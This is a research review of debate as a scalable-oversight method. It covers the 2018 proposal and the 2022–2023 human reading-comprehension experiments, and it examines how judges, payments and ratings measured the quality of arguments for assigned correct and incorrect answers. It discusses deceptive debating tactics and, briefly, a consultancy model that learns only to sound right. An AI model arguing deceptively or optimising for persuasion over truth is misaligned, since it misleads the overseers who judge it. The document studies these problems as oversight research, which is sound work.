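# Judging argument quality in debates between a correct and an incorrect answer

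## How a debate between a right and a wrong answer works

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed way for a person to supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Two debaters, who may be people or AI models, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than either debater reads the arguments and chooses an answer. Researchers hope that each debater, in trying to win, will expose the flaws in the other's case, and that this will lead the judge to a right answer they could not have found alone.

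Since 2022, researchers have tested debate mostly on questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. They usually report judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the correct answer. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how good the arguments were. Judges may do badly because debate failed or because the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, and they may do well only because the other debater didn't make as strong a case as possible.

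### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. In its simplest form, two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then names the winner, which makes the game zero-sum. The game is meant for training a model, which plays against a copy of itself many times with the judge's verdicts as its reward. Afterwards, the model can answer questions without a debate.

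Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow only the most contested line of argument, without listing the beaches, temperatures and air fares, so the judge has to assess only the point where that line ends. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a beginner who cannot evaluate a professional's move can still count the score once two strong players have finished.

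The scheme depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honest debaters win more often than dishonest ones, and a model trained to win should become honest. Irving and colleagues prove a theorem for an idealised version with perfect players and a computer program as judge, but they treat it as an analogy and leave the question about real judges to experiments.

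### Why experiments assign the answers

In the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. An experiment run this way would reveal little, because people are inclined to tell the truth and two honest debaters would often agree. In their own small test, Irving and colleagues therefore made one player honest and the other a liar, and they suggested assigning the sides at random in debates between people. They reasoned that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy. An experiment can test this only against the liars who take part, so a win for the honest player doesn't show that honesty would beat every liar.

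The test used images of handwritten digits and a judge program that saw six pixels of each. Given random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit beforehand, the honest player won 88.9% of games. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, and won if the judge made any mistake, the honest player won 74.4%. The honest player therefore does better when the liar must commit to one wrong answer. Later experiments restrict the liar further by having the researchers choose the wrong answer.

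The debater assigned to argue for the correct answer is usually called the honest debater, and the one assigned the incorrect answer is called the dishonest debater, regardless of what either believes.

Some researchers let a debater choose which answer to defend. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran what they call open debate, in which one model argues for the answer it would have given if simply asked and a second model argues the other side. This is closer to how people would use such a system, but less convenient for comparing the two sides' arguments. A capable model will mostly choose correctly, and the wrong answers it does choose will be the ones it mistook for correct. Assigning the answers produces a case for each side on every question.

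### Where the wrong answers come from

Many of the experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test built from long texts, most of them science-fiction stories. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired writers read each text in full and wrote four-option questions. Five annotators then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer each question, while three or five others read the whole text without a time limit. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried annotators got it wrong but the careful readers settled on an answer. About half of the 6,737 questions are hard. The official answers to these are open to some dispute. When fresh readers answered a sample of questions without a time limit, their majority vote matched the official answer on 89.1% of the hard ones.

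The careful readers also voted for the best distractor, the most tempting wrong option. These votes help select the one wrong answer that a debate needs. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) accepted a wrong option if at least three of the five hurried annotators had chosen it, or if more than half of the careful readers had voted for it. It dropped questions where no wrong option met either condition. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the option with the most votes.

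A tempting wrong answer, or distractor, gives the dishonest debater material to argue from. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that models of that time often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer on tests of academic knowledge. They conceded less on QuALITY, since a long story usually contains passages that seem to support the distractor. The distractor is only a rough guess at the most defensible wrong answer, because the votes used to choose it are noisy. Pang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.21 for the distractor question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kenton and colleagues generally paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong option instead, which may leave a dishonest debater with very little to argue from.

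### Keeping the judge less informed

Debate is meant for AI systems that reason better than their judges. Experimenters have mostly instead used debaters who know more than their judges, and they have done this in two ways.

In the 2022 studies, judges could look at the story but didn't have enough time to read it all. Parrish and colleagues gave them 90 seconds in the single-turn study. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a sequel that added counter-arguments, gave them five minutes. Judges could click on a quotation to see it in context. Since 2023, the usual design has been to show judges only quotations from the story. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges never saw the story itself. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of exact quotations,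 which the software verified as genuine.

Which lies work depends on whether the judge can read the text. A judge who can read it may notice that a quotation means something else in context, while a judge who sees only quotations knows that the words are real but relies on the other debater to supply the context. The quotes-only design is therefore the stricter test of whether a debater can refute a lie. Kenton and colleagues object that hiding the text is an artificial handicap, since future systems will presumably also differ from people in skill at mathematics or logic. They added tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see.

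Researchers also need a condition with only one debater to learn what the second contributes. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limit so that judges would have as much to read per round as in a debate. The design imitates a worst case of training on human ratings, where the raters cannot tell true from false and the model learns only to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

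Consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant is often assigned the wrong answer. Debate can beat consultancy and still be no better than letting the judge answer alone.

### The alien-ship question

The two-turn study prints one randomly chosen question in full. It is about *The Snare* (Smith, 1956), a story in which four people exploring the Moon enter an ancient alien ship. The door shuts and the ship takes off, controlled by a talking machine. Kane, one of the four, eventually forces the machine to turn back by threatening to kill everyone aboard.

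The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct option is "Delivering the passengers in an unharmed condition to its master." The distractor is the same except that the recipients are bounty hunters hunting the passengers.

The first argument for the correct answer fits the story well. Its writer quotes the machine saying that its masters will be displeased "if you arrive in a damaged condition", then Kane asking whether its purpose will be fulfilled if they die, and then the machine's surrender. The writer also notes, correctly, that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

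The argument for the bounty hunters starts from the same line about displeased masters. Its writer correctly points out that "masters" is plural, which exposes a small slip in the correct option. The writer then claims that Kane hints at bounty hunters because he asks, about the machine's remark, "What does that indicate to you?" The quotation is exact, but it stops just before Kane explains that he would build such a machine with a conscience. That conscience is the weakness he exploits, and nothing in the scene is about who the masters are.

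Each side then had one counter-argument, by a new writer. The writer for the bounty hunters accuses the first argument of hiding the masters' ill intent and says that the masters set a trap for these particular people. One quotation offered as evidence, "The end of the line", sounds sinister, but Kane grunts it on reaching a blank wall at the end of a corridor. Another, "like rabbits in a snare!", does describe a trap. But Smith has the aliens leave the ship on the Moon thousands of years earlier, for whoever might one day get there, so the trap cannot have been meant for these four in particular.

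In the counter-argument for the correct answer, the writer repeats that there are no bounty hunters and quotes the machine's assurance that its masters only wish to "question and examine" the passengers. This gives the judge a different explanation for why the masters want the passengers unharmed. In the same quotation, the machine says its masters grew curious thousands of years ago, which contradicts the claim that the trap was meant for particular people, though no one in the debate points this out. The writer also says that the story never refers to the passengers as captives. That word does not appear, but Kane complains that on arrival "we'll be prisoners", so a well-informed reply would have rebutted the point if the format had allowed one.

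### Four meanings of "a good argument"

The exchange shows why "which side argued better?" has several answers. "Better" can mean that the argument's conclusion is true, which in these experiments means that the test marks the answer as correct. A correct answer doesn't show whether the argument itself is good.

A good argument can also mean a sound one, whose claims are accurate and support its conclusion. Even the debater defending the correct answer can argue unsoundly. The remark about captives is a poor reason for a correct answer, and Michael and colleagues record at least one debater who was defending the correct answer and lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

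Persuasiveness, the third quality, is how often or how far an argument moves a judge towards its answer. Khan and colleagues measure it by how often judges pick a debater's answer, which they can do without knowing which answer is correct. They have each debater argue both sides and average the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Persuasiveness also depends on the judge. "The end of the line" might well persuade a judge who sees only quotations but fail with one who clicks through and reads about the corridor.

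Finally, an argument can be judged on its strategic quality, which is how close it comes to the most convincing case anyone could make for the assigned answer. Parrish and colleagues used roughly this standard when they rated a sample of the two-turn arguments. They asked whether the rater could think of a more convincing or more appropriate argument, so as not to mark down the dishonest side merely for being wrong. The first argument for the bounty hunters looks beatable by this standard. Its writer did not use "prisoners" or Kane's description of the ship as a "booby-trap", either of which suggests hunters better than a question about a machine's conscience does. A better argument for that side would still have been unsound and might still have lost.

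### What the judge is supposed to reward

A judge can also follow different rules, and the choice affects what a win says about the arguments.

Michael and colleagues told judges to identify the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for that answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3, before any deduction for length. Debaters were scored on the judge's probability for their own answer, so they had a reason to persuade a judge who was rewarded for accuracy. Under this rule, a clumsy argument can win because its answer already seemed more likely. Using questions about fiction limits this problem, since a judge who has not read the story has little basis for favoring either answer before the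 debate.

Another rule is to reward the better case. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could be told the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". This makes a win more informative about the argument, but a judge who cannot check what is true may reward what merely sounds good. Some judges in the two-turn study leaned toward judging by how answers sounded, without being told to. In a survey after the pilot round, a few said they were reluctant to abstain because they thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct.

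The strictest rule is to vote against anyone caught misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues favour a similar rule for training, in which the judge should punish exposed deception even if the original question stays unanswered. One exposed flaw is enough for a debater to lose, however many other points they made. If debaters with true answers could win despite careless claims, training would not teach them to be careful, and the judge could not trust a statement just because the opponent had not challenged it. When debaters are imperfect, though, the rule can favour the wrong answer. In the alien-ship debate, an opponent who answered the claim about captives by quoting Kane's word "prisoners" might have won the vote for the bounty hunters.

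Michael and colleagues decided against the strict rule because honest debaters make mistakes and a judge cannot always tell a mistake from a lie. Their judges moved towards it anyway, usually turning sharply against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Sometimes this led them to the wrong answer, as when a dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied.

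## Rating arguments against the best one available: the 2022 reading-comprehension studies

Strategic quality is hard to score because someone has to decide how good an argument for a given answer could have been. Parrish and colleagues tried to score it in their two-turn study. In both that study and the earlier single-turn one, judges did about as well without the arguments as with them, so it matters whether the arguments were any good.

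People wrote all of the arguments. Bowman (2022) explained in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that his group chose people over AI because language models of the time struggled with long texts, so skilled writers with a financial incentive would reveal more about whether debate could work.

### One argument for each answer

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers through Upwork. Of 112 applicants, 24 completed a paid trial in which they read a story and wrote ten arguments about it. Two of the researchers scored each trial on how convincing the arguments were, how useful the quotations were, and how closely someone would have to read an argument to choose or rule out an answer.

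The writers then argued for one of the two answers to each question in at most 500 characters, and added one to three quotations from the story. Each writer defended right and wrong answers about equally often, and the researchers did not reveal which were right until judges had voted. Someone who has read the whole story can usually tell, but on disputable questions a writer may have believed the wrong answer they defended.

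Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge who chose a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents for each judge who chose an incorrect one. If seven in ten judges answered correctly, a writer could expect 7 cents per judge for defending the correct answer and 15 cents for defending the incorrect one. Writers therefore had no financial reason to give up on defending an incorrect answer.

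The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They could study the question and its two options for as long as they liked before starting the 90-second clock. Each question paid 15 cents, plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so careless guessing paid poorly. Judges worked in one of three conditions at a time, seeing the story alone, the story and both sides' quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and nobody saw the same question twice.

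Parrish and colleagues also included attention checks in about a tenth of the tasks. Where judges saw quotations or arguments, the checks paired the wrong answer with some taken from a different question. The median score on the checks was 88.9%, so most judges could recognise an argument that had nothing to do with the question.

### Quotations helped and arguments did not

The researchers report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, sorted by which QuALITY readers, hurried or careful, had found the distractor tempting.

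| Who found the distractor tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, even though writers had picked about half of them to support a wrong answer. With the arguments added, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than with quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

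The bottom row matters most for argument quality. Its distractors tempted people who knew the story but mostly not hurried readers, so one might expect them to be the easiest for a dishonest writer to defend. Parrish and colleagues thought it unlikely that better arguments explained the lower accuracy on these questions, since judges also did worst on them when given only the story. That is a fair point about overall accuracy, but on these questions judges' accuracy was 4.6 points lower with the arguments than with quotations alone, against 1.6 and 2.8 points lower on the other questions. Better arguments for the wrong answer would produce this pattern, but the differences are small and reported without a significance test, so they are only a hint.

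It is also unclear how closely judges read. The median judge took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 seconds with quotations alone. Two full-length arguments take perhaps half a minute to read, so judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments, 19 gave unclear replies, and 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who said they read them.

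Ten extra words in an argument also made judges about 1.2 points more likely to choose the answer it defended, and each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Even when judges saw no arguments, an extra quotation added 2.8 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length favoured neither side overall, but a writer could still gain votes by adding words or quotations without making a better case.

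Bowman called the result a very slight reason to think debate would be hard to use in practice. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because each writer worked independently, so nobody could point out the flaws in the other side's case. In a comment on Bowman's post, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate proposal, said he strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated.

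### Hiring people to write rebuttals

The two-turn study reused the first study's arguments and added one counter-argument to each. Parrish and colleagues again recruited through Upwork, where 14 applicants completed a trial set of 15 counter-arguments. Two graders scored every counter-argument from 1 to 5 on three scales.

| Score | How convincing it is | What its quotations do | How it answers the opposing argument |
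|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absurd and easy to rule out | Weaken it | Not at all |
| 2 | Possible but not very likely | Have no bearing on it | A little, but unclearly |
| 3 | Fairly convincing to a reader with limited information | Fit the topic but add nothing useful | Clearly, but with only a vague criticism |
| 4 | Convincing even to a reader who sees the story | Give it some support | Clearly, with a specific flaw but no evidence |
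| 5 | Strongly convincing even to a reader who sees the story and the other argument | Add useful support | Clearly, with a relevant flaw and evidence for it |

The researchers hired the applicants with the highest combined scores. Each averaged at least 3.3, and the group averaged 3.9. Parrish and colleagues report ten hires in their main text but twelve in their appendix.

The new writers saw the full story, both answers, and both opening arguments with their quotations. For each question, they wrote a rebuttal to one of the two arguments. They were told to respond to that argument, not just make a new case for their own side, and they could add quotations. After the first round of writing, they learned how many of three judges had sided with them on each question, then wrote a second round.

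Writers supporting the correct answer received 20 cents for each judge who chose it. Writers supporting an incorrect answer received 75 cents for each judge who chose it or abstained. They could therefore earn as much by leaving a judge undecided as by persuading one, even though confusing a judge may be easier than making a convincing case for an incorrect answer.

The researchers based these bonuses on a pilot in which judges first read the arguments without the story and then had up to five minutes with it. Only the final judgment counted, so writers had to consider that judges could check their quotations.

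### Paying judges to admit uncertainty

Parrish and colleagues chose judges more carefully for the two-turn study. They selected 32 of 144 applicants, based partly on a short persuasive story each applicant wrote about their favourite fruit, and preferred teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. The 16 who did best in the pilot went on to the main experiment.

Each judge answered every question twice, once after the opening round and once after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes each time and could consult the story throughout. In the comparison condition, they saw the same quotations without any arguments. They answered on a seven-position slider that ran from complete confidence in one answer to complete confidence in the other, and the middle position meant abstaining.

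The payments were meant to reward judges for reporting their uncertainty honestly. A fully confident judge gained 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, while a judge who abstained earned 15 cents. Under this rule, judges would earn the most on average by choosing an answer once they were about 60% sure and moving the slider all the way once they were about 70% sure.

Judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues had expected, and a few said in a survey that they did not like to appear indecisive. The researchers then raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents and cut the top reward to 45 cents, with a loss of 55 cents for a fully confident mistake. With these payments, a judge had to be about 75% sure for choosing an answer to make sense, and 85% sure for expressing full confidence to make sense. The researchers also assured judges that abstaining often would not disqualify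 them.

### Judge accuracy in the two-turn study

The results are below. "Lenient" is the original payment rule, and "strict" is the one that encouraged judges to abstain.

| Payment rule and stage | What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, opening round | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Lenient, opening round | Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
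| Lenient, after counter-arguments | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Lenient, after counter-arguments | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strict, opening round | Quotations | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Strict, opening round | Quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Strict, after counter-arguments | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strict, after counter-arguments | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

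Under the lenient rule, judges who read the opening arguments were correct 72.8% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who saw only quotations. After the counter-arguments, accuracy was 72.2% for judges who read them and still 74.8% for the comparison group.

Under the strict rule, accuracy rose between the two judgments by 4.1 points when judges read counter-arguments and by 3.4 points when they did not. Most of the 4.1-point gain must have come from the extra time and quotations, which both groups had.

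Parrish and colleagues tested three factors together in an analysis of variance: whether judges saw arguments, whether it was their first or second judgment, and which payment rule applied. With abstentions left out, neither the individual factors nor any combination of them had a significant effect on how often judges were right. The degrees of freedom in a companion analysis of the full slider correspond to only 13 judges, so the test could easily have missed a true effect of two or three points in either direction. Still, the figures don't suggest a benefit, since the share of correct answers was lower with arguments in all four comparisons.

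Leaving out abstentions also changes the comparison. Among judges who picked an answer in the lenient opening round, 78.1% were right with arguments and 81.4% without. In the strict opening round, the figures were 82.0% and 82.2%. Under the lenient rule, judges who read arguments abstained less, and more of them were confidently wrong. So if the arguments did harm, it was mainly by leading unsure judges to pick an answer.

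That bears on a hope Bowman expressed in April, that failed debates might at least end in a draw rather than a wrong answer. Whether they did here depended on how the researchers paid for a draw. After the two-turn result, Bowman wrote that his group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task with such tight limits on time and discussion. Michael and colleagues later suspected that the fixed length, the lack of contact between judges and debaters, and the judges' access to the story had all contributed to the result.

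### How the ten-point rating worked

Weak arguments could have explained the null result, so Parrish and colleagues checked what the writers had produced for four randomly chosen stories. Four of the researchers rated the arguments, two for each story. Each rater read the whole story first, then went through its questions with the opening arguments, counter-arguments and quotations. Each story had 10 to 14 questions, so the sample had between 40 and 56 questions, with four arguments on each.

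Both raters scored every argument from 1 (poor) to 10 (the best possible). The score depended on whether the rater could think of a more convincing or more appropriate argument. An argument for a false answer could therefore score 10 if the rater saw no better way to defend that answer.

An ordinary scale would have been unfair to arguments for incorrect answers, as the hiring rubric shows. To get the rubric's top score for persuasion, an argument must convince someone who has the story in front of them, which an argument for a plainly false answer can hardly do. Parrish and colleagues wanted to know whether writers had made "the best effort they reasonably could".

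A commenter asked Bowman whether having good arguments for two answers meant that the question was bad. He replied that one of the two arguments was usually quite misleading, and so probably not high-quality by typical definitions. Judges under the time limit could not reliably tell which argument was the misleading one.

The scale is weak because it compares an argument with whatever alternative the rater can think of. The raters had read each story and were scoring dozens of arguments about it, with no bonus for inventing a better lie. If a rater failed to think of a cleverer deception, a mediocre one would get a high score. The wording is also slightly loose, since a rater might mark down a misleading argument because a more honest alternative seemed more "appropriate".

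### Did the raters know which answer was correct?

The raters almost certainly knew which answer was correct in most cases. Parrish and colleagues do not mention hiding the correct answers from them, and doing so would have made little difference, because people who read these stories without a time limit usually find the right answer.

Such knowledge could lower the scores for the incorrect side. A rater who remembers where a quotation comes from will see how the writer has twisted it, and may find the argument weak even if no stronger one exists. The instruction to compare each argument with the best alternative should reduce this effect, but only if raters distinguish between an argument that doesn't convince them and one that could have been better.

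It is also hard to blind raters to the correct answer, because they need to have read the story to know which quotations a writer overlooked and how much better the argument could have been. Raters who hadn't read it could only report whether the argument persuaded them, which the judges had already done. It would have partly helped if each rater had written down the best argument they could find for each side before reading the writers' arguments. They could then have compared each writer's argument with one of their own, though they would still have known which side was right.

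### The scores

| Argument | Average rating | Average difference between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Opening argument for the correct answer | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Opening argument for the incorrect answer | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Counter-argument for the correct answer | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Counter-argument for the incorrect answer | 7.1 | 1.8 |

Arguments for the correct answer scored higher in both rounds, by 0.3 points in the opening arguments and 0.8 points in the counter-arguments. Both gaps are smaller than the typical difference between two raters' scores for the same argument, although an average over dozens of arguments varies less than a single score.

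Parrish and colleagues emphasize that every average rating is above 7, which they take as a sign of reasonably high quality, and they consider the raters fairly consistent. If they are right, poor writing does not explain why the arguments failed to help judges. But an average of 7 also means that raters could often think of something better. For five questions per story, the raters recorded whether a much more convincing argument was possible. Parrish and colleagues do not report how often the answer was yes, which would be more direct evidence than the averages of whether a stronger case for the wrong answer was possible.

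The researchers attribute the gap in ratings between the two sides to there being more ways to mislead a reader about a story than to be accurate about it. A rater reading a misleading argument is therefore more likely to have thought of a different one, and raters tend to give slightly lower ratings to arguments they would have made differently. If so, some of the gap comes from the rating scale itself, and the writers defending incorrect answers were not necessarily less skilled.

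This is plausible, and it would shift the scores in the opposite direction from a rater's failure to think of good lies. Both effects could be present. A rater may easily imagine several other deceptions but miss the most effective one, and then the score reflects how many alternatives came to mind more than how strong the best of them was. We can't use the ratings to separate the two effects.

The explanation fits the opening arguments better than the counter-arguments. Many misleading arguments are possible in both rounds, yet the gap is more than twice as wide in the second. One possible reason is that a writer attacking a false argument has a specific flaw to point out, such as a quotation cut short, while a writer attacking a true one has to find a weakness or invent it. Parrish and colleagues set the higher bonus because they expected counter-arguments against correct answers to be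 harder to write. A perfectly fair scale would not lower a score for that difficulty alone, but writers may fall further short of the best available argument when the task is harder, and then the score should drop. The raters also disagreed most about these counter-arguments, by 1.8 points on average, so they may have been less sure what a good one would look like.

### Whether the rebuttals answered anything

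Since the bonuses depended only on which answer a judge chose, a writer might have ignored the argument they were supposed to attack and written a better version of their own side's opening instead. That would have made the two-turn study another test of separate arguments. The raters therefore also marked whether each counter-argument directly addressed its target. They judged that 90% of the counter-arguments supporting the correct answer did, and 85% of those supporting the incorrect one.

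So the second round did contain real disagreement, and writers ignoring each other doesn't explain why it failed to help judges. However, a counter-argument could pass this check by clearly addressing its target and still miss the flaw that matters. No one could answer a counter-argument either, so a false claim made in the second round went uncorrected unless the judge looked it up.

### Factual and interpretive questions

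The raters found that the writers' strategies depended on the question. On factual questions, where one answer is clearly right and the other is false, writers on the correct side quoted the decisive passages and built a case around them. Writers on the incorrect side had no such passages, and their methods varied more. Some took facts out of context, and others lied. Parrish and colleagues describe the incorrect side as strongly disadvantaged on these questions.

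Interpretive questions ask for a reading of the story, such as its mood. Raters found the two sides more evenly matched on these questions, and several thought the answers were debatable to some extent. Both answers could be correct, with one better or more complete than the other. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make multiple-choice reading tests especially hard to use for debate.

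One example question printed with the single-turn study seems to call for interpretation. The question is what showed the humbleness of Si Pond, a retiring space pilot. The correct option is that he did not realise people at the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar, would consider him a celebrity. The incorrect option is his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch.

The writer for the correct answer points out that Si had dreamed of visiting such a place and is taken aback when a woman there recognises him. That supports humbleness well enough, though in one of the quotations Si is "gratified" by her excitement, which a humble man might not be. The writer for the distractor argues that Si cares nothing for symbols of prestige and wants only enough money to live on, citing the line that he "would have preferred something a bit more tangible" than a watch. This could be modesty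 or a complaint about a cheap present. The writer also never describes how Si behaved at the banquet.

Neither writer had to invent an event. The judge has to decide which of Si's reactions best counts as humble, and checking the quotations will not settle that. A score of 10 is also hard to interpret for this question. The best argument for the distractor is the best available deception when a question is factual, but here it might be a sincere reading of the character that a few careful readers would share.

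Parrish and colleagues do not report how many questions were of each kind, but Pang and colleagues sorted 500 questions from the same reading test by the kind of reasoning they required. They judged that 27.8% called for interpretation or an understanding of symbolism (30% of hard questions and 25% of easy ones), though they did not read the full texts and could put a question in several categories. If the debated questions were similar, roughly a quarter to a third of them had an answer that depended on how one reads the story.

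The average ratings and the average judge accuracy therefore both combine factual and interpretive questions. Arguments may have helped judges on factual questions and misled them on interpretive ones, with the two effects cancelling out. Parrish and colleagues don't break down either result by type of question, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments at OpenAI, described a further problem with interpretive questions in a comment on Bowman's post. She had tried debates about a short story and concluded that they would not work reliably when the dispute was over whether the text implied something. People often don't know why they interpret a passage as they do, because their impression comes from word choice, style and prior expectations, and they can't fully identify these influences when asked to defend it. An honest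 debater may therefore be right but unable to explain why.

Barnes added that the evidence in a story may consist of ten quotations that each count for only a little. To use them well, the honest debater has to estimate how much each one adds and persuade the judge that they don't all make the same point. Writers in the single-turn study were limited to 500 characters and three quotations, so they could not have presented such a case even if they had seen it. Barnes guessed that this shallowness limited the single-turn debates more than any difficulty in explaining an impression did.

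## Separating the evidence available from the use made of it: the 2023 human debates

An argument for a wrong answer can be weak because the story contains little evidence for it, or because the debater used the available evidence poorly. Parrish and colleagues wanted their raters to mark arguments down only for the second reason, but each argument got a single score, so nobody can check whether a lack of evidence also lowered the scores. In their 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues asked debaters separately about the evidence available and the use made of it. Unlike the 2022 studies, they also found that debate helped judges.

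### Debaters, questions and rounds

Nineteen people took part, each as both debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six belonged to the research team, and the last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The lead researcher said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), that the research team had hired half of the debate team. Competitive debaters are used to defending positions they didn't choose, so they should be better than most people at arguing for a wrong answer.

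The researchers used only hard QuALITY questions on which every careful reader had picked the official answer. They also left out questions that those readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. The filter was imperfect, and in one debate about who owns an asteroid, the honest debater opened with a quote and the words "Debate's over", because the quoted line matched the correct option almost word for word.

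Judges began by stating a probability for each answer, and in 91% of debates both probabilities were between 45% and 55%. The two debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge could then comment, ask questions and demand particular quotations before deciding whether to stop or continue for another round. In later rounds the debaters wrote in turn, but the judge saw neither speech until both were submitted, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have revealed who they were.

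In early trials, the judge stayed silent and the debaters agreed when to finish. Those debates often ended too soon because honest debaters, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing their case would be to someone who didn't. Michael and colleagues therefore let the judge decide when to end the debate.

### A worked example of the scoring

Judges and debaters both earned the base-2 logarithmic score described earlier, but only judges lost 0.05 for each extra round.

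One debate asked why Pashkov, a Soviet agent in the spy story *The Cool War*, sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm. The correct answer was that he wants to use the Cubans as a scapegoat, and the incorrect answer was that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge's confidence in the correct answer started at 50%, fell to 30% after the opening statements, rose to 60% after the second round and reached 99% after the third.

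The judge scored about −0.01, the logarithm of 0.99, minus 0.10 for prolonging the debate twice, for a total of −0.11. The honest debater scored −0.01 and the dishonest one scored −6.64, the logarithm of 0.01. If the judge had stopped after the opening statements, both the judge and the honest debater would have scored −1.74, and the dishonest debater −0.51.

Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. A judge who is 70% sure scores −0.88 on average by saying 70%, but −2.00 by saying 99%. The rule also gives a losing debater a reason to keep trying, since raising the judge's probability from 1% to 10% gains 3.3 points, while raising it from 50% to 60% gains only about 0.3. But judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score. The researchers relied instead on three leaderboards, one each for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters.

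### The feedback form

After each debate, everyone learned the official answer and filled in a form. Debaters rated both themselves and their opponent from 1 to 5 on most items, including these two:

| Item | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence in the story for each side | Nothing to latch onto | Clear and convincing |
| How effectively each side used the evidence available | Not at all | Best possible |

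They also rated how accurately each side represented the story, how clear the arguments were, and how well each debater answered the other and adapted to the judge. Judges hadn't read the story and couldn't say what evidence was available, so they rated how compelling each debater's evidence was in the debate itself.

If arguments for wrong answers turn out to be weaker on average, there are two possible explanations. The story may have contained very little evidence for the wrong answer, and dishonest debaters may have used it nearly as well as anyone could. Honest debaters would then be winning because the correct answer has better evidence behind it, as advocates of debate hope, and their advantage should persist as debaters improve. Alternatively, the story may have contained plenty of evidence for both sides, and the dishonest debaters may have used theirs poorly. In that case a more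 skilful liar might win, and we could infer little from high judge accuracy about how debate would work with stronger debaters.

The two ratings can also differ for an honest debater. In a debate about *Stalemate in Space*, the question was whether Perat, a telepath, trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him, or manipulated her after probing her true thoughts. The first answer was correct, and its debater had a good quotation for it: Perat "had accepted her at her own face value, as supplied by her false memories". After two rounds the judge was 75% sure of the correct answer. But the honest debater had also claimed that a different woman shot Evelyn's father, which Michael and colleagues identify as a deliberate lie. The opponent pointed out that only Evelyn and Perat were on the balcony at the time, and the judge ended 99% sure of the wrong answer. A fair rater would score this debater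 high on the evidence available in the story and low on the use made of it.

The form has its own weaknesses. Debaters filled it in knowing who had won, so a loser may have blamed the story for offering too little evidence rather than their own use of it. Judging whether someone made the "best possible" use of evidence for a wrong answer also requires imagining better lies, as it did for the raters in 2022. Debaters could only count evidence they had noticed, so a passage they both missed would not lower either side's score for using the evidence.

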